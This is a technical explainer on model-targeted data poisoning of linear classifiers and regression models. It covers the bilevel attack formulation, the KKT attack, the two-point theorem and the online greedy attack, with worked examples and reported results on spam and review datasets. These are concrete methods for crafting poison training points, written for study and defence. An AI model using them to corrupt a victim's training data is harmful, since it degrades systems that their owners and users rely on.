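# Data poisoning aimed at a chosen target model

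## How poisoned data can be aimed at a chosen model

Data poisoning attacks a machine learning system through its training data. The attacker slips crafted examples into the training set, the owner trains as usual, and the model makes errors that suit the attacker. The textbook case is a spam filter that retrains periodically on new mail. A spammer can send it messages full of words that normally occur in legitimate mail, and the filter becomes less accurate once it has learned from them.

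An indiscriminate poisoning attack raises the error over the whole test distribution, while a subpopulation attack raises it on one defined group and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. An attacker can build the poison in two ways, which Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) named in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*. An objective-driven attack searches directly for the training points that do the most harm. A model-targeted attack first chooses a particular damaging model, down to its parameter values, and then looks for training points that lead the victim's training to it. Model-targeted poisoning is easy to confuse with "targeted" poisoning, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a wrong answer on specific test samples and does not care which parameters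 produce it.

### Training as minimization

A model's behavior depends on a vector of adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$. Take a linear classifier with two classes: each example has a feature vector $x$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model fits one example, and $L(\theta; D)$ stands for the sum of the losses over a dataset $D$. Training on $n$ honest examples, the clean data $D_c$, means solving

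$$\theta_c = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta; D_c) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

The first term is the average loss. The second is a regularization penalty, usually half the squared length of $\theta$, which discourages extreme parameters. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The result, $\theta_c$, is the clean model.

Three losses come up often. In the table, $m = y\,\theta^\top x$ is the margin, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right.

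| Loss | Usual model | Formula | Gradient with respect to $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | Support vector machine (SVM) | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | $-y\,x$ if $m<1$; zero if $m>1$ |
| Logistic | Logistic regression | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | $-y\,x/(1+e^{m})$ |
| Squared | Linear regression ($y$ any number) | $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\theta^\top x)^2$ | $(\theta^\top x-y)\,x$ |

When the classifier gets an example comfortably right, with $m=2$, the hinge loss is 0 and the logistic loss is about 0.13. When it gets an example wrong, with $m=-1$, the losses are 2 and about 1.31.

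The gradient in the last column is the vector of slopes, one per parameter. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The hinge loss has a kink at $m=1$, so it has no single slope there. Any vector between the two one-sided gradients at the kink counts as a subgradient, and the condition "the gradient is zero" becomes "some subgradient is zero".

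All three losses are convex in $\theta$, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph. Any $\theta$ with zero gradient therefore minimizes the loss, and the squared-length penalty makes that minimizer unique. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) prove this in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* for logistic regression with a penalty of any positive strength. This lets them replace the training step with one equation that sets the gradient to zero.

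The loss of a deep network is not convex in its parameters, so a zero gradient can mark a shallow local minimum, a saddle point or even a maximum. For such models, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, require only that the (sub)gradient vanish at the target. Gradient descent that starts exactly at the target then stays there, but training from a random start is not guaranteed to end there.

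### The nested problem

Now the attacker adds a set $D_p$ of poison points. The poison ratio $\varepsilon$ is the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones, so $\varepsilon = 0.03$ means three added per hundred clean, and a value above 1 means more poison than clean data. The victim trains on everything and obtains the induced model $\theta_{atk}$. Leaving aside any filter for suspicious points, the attacker's problem as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, pose it is

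$$\max_{D_p} \; L(\theta_{atk}; D_{test}) \quad \text{with} \quad |D_p| = \varepsilon n,$$

$$\theta_{atk} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

(The attacker really cares about the error rate. But the error rate moves in jumps and offers no slope to climb, so the test loss stands in for it.)

This is a bilevel optimization problem, one optimization nested inside another. The poison points affect the test loss only through $\theta_{atk}$, and computing $\theta_{atk}$ takes a full training run.

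*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes the classic objective-driven attack, which tackles the nested problem directly. The attacker copies a point from the class they want to damage, flips its label and adds it to the training set. They re-solve the SVM, compute how the hinge loss on a separate validation set would change if the poison point moved slightly, and move the point a small step in a direction that increases the loss. They repeat this until the gains become negligible. In sample runs on telling two handwritten digits apart, with 100 training images, a single poison point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

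Gradient ascent takes a lot of computation, and the point where it stops can also be a problem. Each step requires solving the training problem again. The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) still does this, initializing and training the model anew each time it updates the poison. Each gradient must also account for how the trained parameters shift when a poison point moves, which generally requires working with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. On a dataset of Enron emails, Koh and colleagues needed 286 minutes to reach 17% test error this way, even with a graphics processor, while their two-step alternative took 27 seconds without one.

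Gradient ascent is slow, and it does not reliably find the best attack. Training may be convex in $\theta$, but the attacker must also choose the poison features, which multiply the parameters. The product of two unknowns is not convex, so the surface has many peaks and gradient ascent stops at whichever one it reaches. Exact solvers can rule out a better peak, but so far only on very small problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) encoded data, training and testing as one large mixed-integer program. For a linear classifier on 100 training points, their solver could prove an attack optimal within an hour only when the attacker flipped five labels or fewer. Costa and colleagues' reformulation gave much tighter bounds on the worst possible damage, but they still found it difficult to certify a global optimum.

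### Fixing the model first

The way around this is to stop treating the trained model as an unknown. The attacker first chooses a target model $\theta_p$ that does the desired damage. The remaining task is to find poison points for which

$$\theta_p = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)n} L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p) + \lambda R(\theta).$$

The attacker no longer needs to consider the test loss or work out how $\theta_{atk}$ changes when a poison point moves slightly. For a convex loss, the condition is that the gradient of the training objective is zero at $\theta_p$. The attacker can compute the clean data's contribution to that gradient in advance, and the poison's contribution must cancel the sum of the clean data's contribution and the penalty's gradient.

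As a toy example, suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, used as the prediction for everyone and trained with squared loss and no penalty. Training then returns the average of the data. A hundred clean values average 0, and the attacker wants $\theta_p = 1$. At $\theta = 1$ the clean gradients sum to $100 \times (1-0) = 100$, so the poison gradients must sum to $-100$. Three poison points with value $34\tfrac{1}{3}$ achieve this. If the system rejects values above 5, each poison point contributes $-4$ at best, so the attacker needs 25 of them. If it rejects values above 1, no number of poison points is enough.

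With a fixed target model, one can ask how many poison points are needed to produce it, and whether any number is enough. Both questions are much harder to pose when the goal is only to cause as much error as possible, because that goal doesn't specify a model. Suya and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of points a given target requires, and Lu and colleagues show that no choice of poison points can produce some targets at a given poisoning ratio.

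Aiming at a target model also makes the method more general. The attacker's goal affects only the choice of target model $\theta_p$, so a method that can steer training to one target can be reused for another. An attack on overall accuracy and an attack on one group of people can therefore use the same method once their targets are chosen. Objective-driven methods can be harder to reuse. One of the strongest avoids bad local optima with a reformulation that applies only to indiscriminate attacks.

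Suya and colleagues credit *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) with the first use of a target model in a poisoning attack. Mei and Zhu scored an attack by the distance between the trained model and a chosen one, plus a penalty for the amount of tampering. In one experiment, they altered the features of existing emails until a spam classifier gave no weight to the word "credit". They searched by gradient descent, using the training problem's optimality conditions, so their attack could still get stuck in bad local optima.

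The drawback of this split is that the attacker has to choose a good target $\theta_p$. Koh and colleagues point out that a good target has high test error but fits the clean data tolerably well. If it fits the clean data badly, some other model will probably have a lower loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, and training will produce that model instead. These two requirements conflict, most of all in an indiscriminate attack, where the test data resemble the clean data. Even an attack that reaches its target exactly is mediocre if the target was poorly chosen. Costa and colleagues make the related point that existing guarantees concern reaching a target as the number of poison points grows, not doing the most damage with a fixed number.

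Choosing the target model can itself be a bilevel problem, even when an attack is split up to avoid one. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attack world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. They consider the direct bilevel problem intractable, so they split it in two. They first find a harmful world model that stays close to the real dynamics, then alter part of the fine-tuning data so that training moves the victim's model toward it. A world model does harm only through the plans an agent makes with it, so the first step is still a bilevel problem, with the agent's planning as the inner problem. Because of the split, though, that step doesn't have to account for the victim's fine-tuning.

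### What the attacker knows and controls

Most work on model-targeted attacks assumes the same sequence of events, which Suya and colleagues adapted from earlier work on indiscriminate poisoning:

1. Nature supplies $n$ clean points, drawn at random from the true distribution.
2. The attacker, who sees those points and knows the training procedure, picks a target model $\theta_p$.
3. The attacker builds the poison points $D_p$.
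4. The victim trains on $D_c \cup D_p$ and obtains $\theta_{atk}$, which the attacker hopes is close to $\theta_p$.

An attacker who knows the training procedure knows the loss, the form of the model and the strength of the penalty. The attacker may add poison points with any features and labels that the input format permits, but may not change or remove the clean data.

The restriction to adding points is realistic. As Biggio and colleagues observe, attackers seldom have access to an existing training database, but they can often contribute to the next one. For example, security companies collect malware samples from public repositories and decoy machines, where anyone can leave a sample. Removing or editing stored records typically requires administrative access, which some attacks assume. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025),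 on intelligent transportation systems, perturbs existing data, as Mei and Zhu did.

Full knowledge of the clean data is much less realistic, and researchers mostly say so. Biggio and colleagues call it generally unrealistic and suggest that a real attacker could collect a substitute dataset from the same source. Mei and Zhu assume full knowledge of the learning algorithm, which they call a strong assumption that serves as a starting point. The main argument for assuming full knowledge is that a defense that relies on the attacker's ignorance fails when information leaks. Koh and colleagues therefore appeal to "security by design" and assume the attacker knows even the test set. The assumption is also more realistic in some settings. Hu and colleagues note that anyone can inspect an open-weight model before a developer fine-tunes it.

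The assumption that the attacker knows everything limits successful attacks more than it limits lower bounds. If an attacker with full knowledge needs at least 1,000 poison points to reach some model exactly, then an attacker who knows less needs at least as many, so the bound also holds in practice. A successful attack with full knowledge shows how much damage is possible, but an outsider who has to guess at the data and the training procedure may do much less.

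## The KKT attack: solving for poison from the optimality conditions

After choosing a target model, the attacker needs poison points whose gradients cancel the clean data's gradients at that model. Koh and colleagues turned this requirement into the KKT attack, which can run in seconds against a support vector machine. The name refers to the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of a well-behaved constrained optimization problem. Training usually puts no constraints on $\theta$, so the only condition left is that the gradient of the training objective is zero.

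### Replacing the training run with an equation

Leave the penalty aside for the moment. If the loss is strictly convex and smooth, training on the clean and poisoned data returns $\theta_p$ exactly when

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\;=\;0.$$

Write $g_c$ for the average clean gradient at the target, which is the first sum divided by $n$ and which the attacker already knows. The condition becomes

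$$g_c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;x,y)=0,$$

and the only unknowns left are the poison points. There may be no exact solution, because the attacker has only $\varepsilon n$ points to place and must take them from some set $F$ of allowed points. Koh and colleagues therefore minimize the squared length of the left-hand side:

$$\min_{D_p\subseteq F,\;|D_p|=\varepsilon n}\;\Big\|\,g_c+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\Big\|^2.$$

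A squared length is never negative, and it is zero only when the vector is zero. So if some allowed poison produces $\theta_p$ exactly, that poison solves the minimization. If none does, the solution is the poison that leaves the smallest gradient at $\theta_p$.

A small leftover gradient doesn't guarantee that the trained model ends up near the target. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ in the training objective, a standard inequality for convex functions gives

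$$\|\theta_{atk}-\theta_p\|\;\le\;\frac{r}{\lambda},$$

where $r$ is the length of the full objective's gradient at $\theta_p$. Suppose $r=0.009$. With $\lambda=0.09$, the induced model lies within 0.1 of the target. With $\lambda=0.01$, the inequality guarantees only 0.9. A weakly penalized model can therefore land some way off even when the attacker has nearly solved the equation.

Mei and Zhu had already used the KKT conditions to remove the inner training problem, but they kept $\theta$ as an unknown that changes with the data. At each step of gradient descent, they changed the data a little, solved for the new $\theta$, and used the implicit function theorem to calculate how $\theta$ would respond to the next change. In one experiment, they edited the features of 1,600 wines so that a support vector machine would treat alcohol as almost the only sign of quality. The method reached its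 target with about 28% less tampering than a simple baseline that moved each wine separately. Koh and colleagues instead fix $\theta$ at the target's known values, so they don't have to track a trained model while they search for the poison.

### A regression line that one point reverses

A regression with a single weight $w$ and no intercept is small enough to solve by hand. The model predicts $wx$, and the loss on one point is $\tfrac12(y-wx)^2$, with gradient $(wx-y)\,x$. Take 100 clean points for which the average of $x^2$ is 1 and the average of $xy$ is 1. Least squares returns

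$$w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2}=\frac{100}{100}=1.$$

The attacker wants to reverse the slope, so the target is $w=-1$. There the average clean gradient is $(-1)(1)-1=-2$, which adds up to $-200$ over the hundred points. The poison has to contribute $+200$. A single point at $x=10$, $y=-30$ does it:

$$(wx-y)\,x=(-10+30)\times 10=200.$$

Refitting confirms the answer. The new point adds $-300$ to $\sum xy$ and $100$ to $\sum x^2$, so the new slope is $(100-300)/(100+100)=-200/200=-1$. One added point, a poison ratio of 0.01, changed the slope from $1$ to $-1$, and the attacker found it without training a model.

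The solution isn't unique. The point $x=20$, $y=-30$ also contributes 200 and gives a slope of $-1$. The attacker also doesn't need the hundred clean records, because the calculation uses only two averages.

The number of poison points the attacker needs depends heavily on which points the system accepts. If it rejects any $x$ outside the range $-1$ to 1 and any $y$ outside $-3$ to 3, the most one point can contribute to the gradient at the target is $(-1+3)\times 1=2$. The attacker now needs 100 copies of the point $(1,-3)$, as many as there are clean points. With only 50 copies, half of the clean gradient is left over. Training then returns a slope of $(100-150)/(100+50)=-\tfrac13$, which is far from the target but still has the opposite sign to the clean slope.

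Mei and Zhu give a real example in which altering one point is enough. In their data, the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen trends downward from 1900 to 2000. The attacker wants to hide this trend by changing the recorded counts. If the attacker minimizes the total change in days, the best attack alters a single year. Minimizing the sum of the squared changes instead spreads small changes over nearly all the years. Both solutions follow from the least-squares formula without any search.

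### The support vector machine version

Koh and colleagues ran their main experiments on linear support vector machines with the hinge loss, where the equation takes a convenient form. A poison point whose margin at $\theta_p$ is above 1 contributes nothing because its gradient is zero. If the margin is below 1, the point contributes $-x$ when its label is $+1$ and $+x$ when its label is $-1$, no matter how badly the target model misclassifies it.

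Suppose all the positive poison points sit at one place, $x_+$, and all the negative ones at another, $x_-$. (The theorem in the next part shows that the attacker loses nothing by this.) Let $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ be the numbers of positive and negative poison points, each divided by $n$. The attacker solves

$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-,\,\varepsilon_+,\,\varepsilon_-}\;\big\|\,g_c-\varepsilon_+x_++\varepsilon_-x_-+(1+\varepsilon)\lambda\theta_p\,\big\|^2$$

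subject to

$$\theta_p^\top x_+\le 1,\qquad -\theta_p^\top x_-\le 1,\qquad \varepsilon_++\varepsilon_-=\varepsilon,$$

with both points in the allowed set. The two inequalities keep each point's margin at or below 1, so that it pulls on the model at all. In the journal version, the second of these constraints mistakenly repeats $x_+$ where it should have $x_-$.

The last term inside the norm is the penalty's gradient, $\lambda\theta_p$, multiplied by $1+\varepsilon$. The factor comes from rescaling to match $g_c$, which averages over $n$ points, whereas training averages the loss over $(1+\varepsilon)n$. Koh and colleagues omit this factor, which changes the term by only 3% at the poison ratio they use.

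As written, the problem is not convex, because the unknown $\varepsilon_+$ multiplies the unknown $x_+$, and likewise for the negative point. If the attacker fixes the split, say at two positive points for every negative one, the expression inside the norm becomes linear in $x_+$ and $x_-$, so its squared length is convex. The margin constraints are also linear. The whole problem is then convex, provided the allowed feature vectors of each class form a convex set. Every local minimum is therefore global, and a general-purpose solver can find one.

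The attacker then repeats this for a range of splits and keeps the one with the smallest leftover. With two classes, this grid search takes little compute. At 3% of a training set of 4,137 emails, the attacker has 124 poison points, so there are only 125 ways to split them between the classes, and a coarser grid skips most of those.

Setting the norm to zero shows what a small budget costs the attacker:

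$$\varepsilon_+x_+-\varepsilon_-x_-=g_c+(1+\varepsilon)\lambda\theta_p.$$

The right-hand side hardly depends on the amount of poison. If the attacker halves the number of poisoned points but keeps the same split, the feature vectors must be roughly twice as long to produce the difference on the left. With few enough points, the required vectors fall outside the allowed set, and no split gives an exact solution.

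### Why two distinct points are enough

The poison affects the optimality condition only through the sum of its gradients, so two sets of poison with the same sum produce the same model. How many distinct points does an attacker need to match any sum that a larger set could achieve?

Carathéodory's theorem in convex geometry gives a general answer. In $d$ dimensions, any weighted average of points from a set is also a weighted average of at most $d+1$ of them. The smallest number that always suffices for a given set is its Carathéodory number, which can be less than $d+1$. The general bound is little help here because the Enron spam data have 511 features, so the bound allows up to 512 distinct points, and the attacker can place only 124.

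Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker needs at most two distinct poison points against two-class support vector machines and logistic regression. Suppose the victim minimizes average loss plus a penalty, the allowed set stays fixed, and the allowed feature vectors of each class form a convex set. If $k$ poison points make training return $\theta$, then so does some collection of at most $k$ points with all its positive points at one location and all its negative points at another. This second collection may need fractional copies, such as 40.6 copies of a point. Their proof relates the number of distinct points to the Carathéodory number of the set of available gradients, then shows that the hinge and logistic losses give that set a shape for which two distinct points are enough.

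For example, under the hinge loss, three positive poison points with margins 0.5, $-1$ and $-2.5$ have gradients $-x_1$, $-x_2$ and $-x_3$, which sum to $-3\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the points. This average is an allowed point because the set is convex. Its margin is the average margin, $-1$, so its gradient is $-\bar{x}$. Three copies of $\bar{x}$ can therefore replace the three points without changing the total gradient. A point at the kink, where the margin is 1, can have any weight between 0 and 1, which is one way fractional copies arise.

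In logistic regression, each gradient carries a weight that depends on the point's margin $m$. The gradient is $-y\,h(m)\,x$ with $h(m)=1/(1+e^{m})$, so a point that the model already gets right counts for less. To merge $k$ points of one class, give each the share $p_i=h(m_i)/\sum_j h(m_j)$ and place the new point at the weighted average $\bar{x}=\sum_i p_ix_i$. Its margin is $\bar{m}=\sum_i p_im_i$, and matching the old sum takes

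$$\frac{\sum_i h(m_i)}{h(\bar{m})}$$

copies. This number is never larger than $k$, because

$$\log h(\bar{m})\;\ge\;\sum_i p_i\log h(m_i)\;\ge\;\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i h(m_i)\Big).$$

The left inequality holds because $\log h$ is concave, and the right one because $\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ is at least $-\log k$. Koh and colleagues extend the result to any loss that depends only on the margin and whose derivatives meet a condition that amounts to the same concavity.

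With margins of 0 and 2, for example, the weights are 0.5 and about 0.119. The merged point has a margin of about 0.385 and a weight of about 0.405, so the attacker needs 0.619/0.405, or about 1.53, copies of it, which is almost half a point fewer than the original two. But the attacker can only add whole copies, and rounding up to two would push the model about 30% too hard. Rounding matters far less when the attacker has a hundred or more copies to place.

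Using only two distinct points saves a lot of computation. An attacker who optimized all 124 Enron points separately would have to choose 63,364 feature values, compared with 1,022 for two distinct points, plus how to split the 124 points between them.

Real data don't always meet the theorem's conditions. In the Enron data each feature is a word count, so only whole numbers are valid and the allowed set isn't convex. Koh and colleagues allow fractional counts when solving the problem and then round at random, so that a count of 2.3 becomes 3 with probability 0.3 and 2 otherwise. This preserves each count on average, but the copies are no longer identical and the gradients no longer cancel exactly.

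### Tests on spam and film reviews

The main tests used two text datasets. Enron has 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails, and a support vector machine trained on the clean data misclassifies 2.9% of the test emails. IMDB, a collection of film reviews labeled positive or negative, has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, with 89,527 features and a test error of 11.9% without poison. The poison ratio was 3%, or about 124 emails and 750 reviews. Koh and colleagues included filters that discard outlying points and scored each attack by its result against the filter that limited it most.

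Koh and colleagues' KKT attack raised the error on Enron to 22.5%. Their gradient-based influence attack reached 18.3%. It moves the poison points in the direction that increases the test loss, as in the classic attack on support vector machines. A third attack, min–max, repeatedly adds points that the current model fits badly but the target model fits well. It uses the same target models as the KKT attack but works only when the attacker wants to raise the error on the whole distribution. IMDB was too large for the influence attack, but the KKT and min–max attacks raised the error there to as much as 29%.

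| Attack | Enron error, test set known | Enron error, test set unknown | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min–max | 23.7% | 19.0% | 28 minutes |

The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack. Koh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the second-derivative calculations in each step of the influence attack's gradient ascent. The KKT attack instead solves convex problems, which standard solvers handle quickly. The two-point theorem does not explain the gap, because the influence attack also placed its poison at two distinct points. This speedup is specific to the setting, since a linear support vector machine is close to the best case for the KKT attack.

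Koh and colleagues found that an attack could do more damage by falling short of an ambitious target than by exactly reaching a modest one. Because each target takes so little time, they generated a set of candidates with a heuristic that retrains on mislabeled test examples, ran the attack on each, and kept the result with the highest test loss.

When Koh and colleagues hid the test set from the attacker and substituted the training data, the KKT attack added about 70% as much error as before, and the influence attack added about half as much. They suggest that the influence attack overfits to the test examples. The KKT attack uses those examples mainly to choose a target, and its poison depends on the target and the training data.

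An attacker who doesn't know the training data may be able to use a substitute dataset. The clean data affect the attack mainly through their average gradient $g_c$, which should be nearly the same for another large sample from the same source. Koh and colleagues therefore expect a substitute to work about as well when the training set is large, though they did not test this.

They did test a wrong guess about the penalty, with the attacker assuming $\lambda=0.09$ while the victim used values from 0.009 to 0.9. In tests with a filter based on distance from the class average, the error generally rose as the penalty grew, so a stronger penalty is not a dependable defense against this kind of poison, even though it limits how far any single point can move the model. Their explanation is that a strongly penalized model has trouble fitting the clean and the poisoned points at the same time, and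 errors on the clean points carry over to the test set.

### Where the method breaks down

The KKT attack's speed depends on having two classes and a hinge loss, although Xu and colleagues still group it with later model-targeted attacks. With more classes, the grid search becomes infeasible. Koh and colleagues show that attacking a support vector machine with $k$ classes takes $k(k-1)$ distinct points, and the attacker has to decide how to divide the poison among them. If the attacker considers only shares in steps of one tenth, there are 11 possible splits for two classes, 3,003 for three, and more than 15 trillion for the ten handwritten digits, which require 90 distinct points. When Koh and colleagues attacked a ten-digit classifier, they used the min–max attack, which chooses the class of each poison point as it goes.

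Under the logistic loss, a good pair of poison points is hard to find even with two classes, although the two-point theorem still guarantees that one exists whenever any good poison does. Under the hinge loss, moving a poison point changes its gradient in direct proportion as long as its margin stays below 1. Under the logistic loss, the weight $h(m)$ changes as well. A point's gradient component along the target's own direction is proportional to $m/(1+e^m)$, which rises from 0 at a margin of 0 to about 0.27 at a margin of 1, then falls to about 0.14 at a margin of 3. Because of this rise and fall, the squared norm is no longer convex, even after the attacker fixes the split.

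Suya and colleagues tested the KKT attack on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. They gave it a logistic regression target with 67.3% accuracy and allowed it 181 poison points, but the poisoned model scored 99.5%, slightly better than the clean model's 98.5%. Their own attack, which adds points one at a time, came much closer to the same target. They describe the KKT attack as limited to margin-based losses. The gradient equation is more general, as the regression example shows, but the two-point theorem and the convex solver do not necessarily apply to other losses.

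*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) restates the attack only for convex losses. Koh and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. They note that poison that works on a network trained from one random starting point may fail on the same network trained from another.

Even against a support vector machine, the attacker has to choose the number of poison points in advance, because $\varepsilon$ is part of the optimization problem. The method doesn't show how many points the target requires, and trying a different number means running the whole optimization again. For this reason, Suya and colleagues tried only five sizes per target. In one of their tests, on census records, the target model misclassified every member of a chosen low-income group. The KKT attack cut the victim's accuracy on that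 group from 100% to 1.1% with about 1,490 poison points, but only to 15.4% with 1,866. They suspect that the attack often fails because it tries to reproduce the target exactly with too few points, in cases where a method that only approximated the target would succeed.

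## The online greedy attack and its proof of convergence

The KKT attack needs the number of poison points in advance and places them all at once. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack that places them one at a time. It retrains the model after each addition, then greedily picks the best next point for that model, without planning ahead. It is the first model-targeted attack with a proof that the victim's model approaches the target as the amount of poison grows. The proof covers convex losses with a suitable penalty, including the logistic loss, on which the KKT attack fails. It applies to any attainable target, meaning any model that training could produce from some dataset of allowed points.

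### One point at a time

The attacker starts with the clean data and a target $\theta_p$, then repeats three steps:

1. Train on the clean data and all the poison points so far. Call the result $\theta_t$.
2. Search the allowed points for the one where the current model's loss most exceeds the target's:
$$(x_t,y_t)=\arg\max_{(x,y)}\;\big[\ell(\theta_t;x,y)-\ell(\theta_p;x,y)\big].$$
3. Add that point to the poison set.

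Training returns the model with the lowest total loss. At the start, the clean model's total loss is lower than the target's by a fixed amount. Each new poison point is the allowed point that most increases the current model's loss relative to the target's. After enough additions, no model that differs much from the target can have a lower total loss than the target.

The attacker can stop when the budget runs out, when the error is high enough, or when the largest gap in step 2 falls below a threshold. The last rule requires no extra computation, because step 2 already computes the gap. The attack also produces points in order of priority, so an attacker who can insert only 200 of 500 points can use the first 200.

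The attacker can solve step 2 exactly for a support vector machine. Once the label is fixed, each of the two hinge losses is either zero or a linear function of the features, depending on whether the point's margin is above or below 1. This splits the allowed set into at most four regions, and the difference between the losses is linear within each. A standard solver finds the maximum in every region, and the attacker takes the largest. The difference between two logistic losses is not piecewise linear, so Suya and colleagues search for the best point by gradient ascent from several random starts, which can miss the true maximum. They note that a similar guarantee still holds if the search always finds a loss difference that is at least some fixed fraction of the maximum.

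The attacker can spend less time retraining by adding several copies of a point at each step. On MNIST 1–7, a set of images of handwritten 1s and 7s, adding two copies at a time roughly halved the running time and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

### Measuring distance by loss

The gap in step 2 also measures how far the attack still has to go. Suya and colleagues call it the loss-based distance:

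$$D(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\max_{(x,y)}\;\big[\ell(\theta_1;x,y)-\ell(\theta_2;x,y)\big].$$

If $D(\theta_1,\theta_2)$ and $D(\theta_2,\theta_1)$ are both small, the two models have nearly the same loss on every allowed point and so behave almost identically. The two values can differ, so $D$ is not a true distance. The attack reduces $D(\theta_t,\theta_p)$, the largest amount by which the current model's loss exceeds the target's on any allowed point.

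For the hinge loss, a small loss-based distance also forces the parameters close together. Suppose the absolute values of the parameters sum to at most $r$ in each of two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Take a point with label $-1$ whose $i$-th feature is $+1/r$ if $\theta_i>\theta'_i$ and $-1/r$ otherwise. Both models give this point a score between $-1$ and 1, so neither hinge loss has flattened out at zero, and the difference between the losses is exactly

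$$\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta'_i)\,x_i=\frac{1}{r}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. If the loss-based distance from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is at most $\kappa$, this difference is at most $\kappa$ too, so $\|\theta-\theta'\|_1\le r\kappa$. With $r=5$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the parameters differ by at most 0.05 in total.

The argument holds only if that point is allowed. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so features cannot be negative, but an attacker can split the point into two, one for each label, and the same reasoning gives $2r\kappa$ if $r \geq 1$. Suya and colleagues prove a parameter bound only for the hinge loss. For other losses, their theorem covers only the loss values.

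### Ten clean points at zero

We can work through the attack by hand using a model with one parameter. The loss is $(\theta-x)^2/2$ with no penalty, so training returns the average of the data. Allowed points lie between $-1$ and 1, ten clean points are at 0, and the target is 0.5.

When the current model $\theta$ is below 0.5, its loss exceeds the target's by

$$(0.5-\theta)\Big(x-\frac{\theta+0.5}{2}\Big).$$

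This grows with $x$, so the attack adds $x=1$ every time. After $k$ additions the model is $\theta = k/(10+k)$, and its loss-based distance to the target is $(0.5-\theta)(1.5-\theta)/2$.

| Poison points added | Model | Loss-based distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.097 |
| 9 | 0.474 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The attack reaches the target at $k=10$, when there are as many poisoning points as clean points. No other choice of points could reach it with fewer, because the clean gradients at the target sum to 5 and each allowed point can cancel at most 0.5 of that.

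An attacker who keeps adding points after the tenth can move the model away from the target. After ten points the model is at the target, 0.5, so the gap is zero at every allowed point and all of them tie. If the attack adds another $x=1$, the model overshoots to $11/21$, or about 0.524. The attack then picks $x=-1$, which moves the model to $10/22$, or about 0.455.

The target must also be attainable. The average of points between $-1$ and 1 stays in that range, so the model cannot reach a target of 1.5. If the attacker tries anyway, the loss-based distance falls to zero when the model reaches 0.5, which is still one unit from the target. Past that point, the model fits every allowed point better than the target does, and the distance becomes negative. An attacker who used the distance to decide when to stop would wrongly conclude that the attack had succeeded.

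### Why the attack converges

The proof borrows from online learning, a branch of theory in which a learner plays a game in rounds. In every round the learner commits to a model, the environment reveals a loss function, and the learner pays the loss. The learner's regret is the total it has paid minus the total that the best single model would have paid over the same rounds. One simple strategy, follow-the-leader, always plays the model with the lowest total loss on the rounds so far. McMahan (2014), in *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning*, remarks that the environment need not be malicious. Here it is: the victim is the learner and the attacker is the environment. (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had set up an indiscriminate attack this way in 2017, and Suya and colleagues credit it as their inspiration.)

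To make the match exact, let round 0 deliver all $n$ clean points and let each later round deliver one poison point:

$$f_0(\theta)=L(\theta;D_c)+n\lambda R(\theta),\qquad f_t(\theta)=\ell(\theta;x_t,y_t)+\lambda R(\theta)\quad (t\ge 1).$$

Dividing the sum of $f_0$ through $f_{t-1}$ by $n+t-1$ gives the victim's training objective on the clean data and the first $t-1$ poison points. The model from step 1 of the attack is therefore the one follow-the-leader would play.

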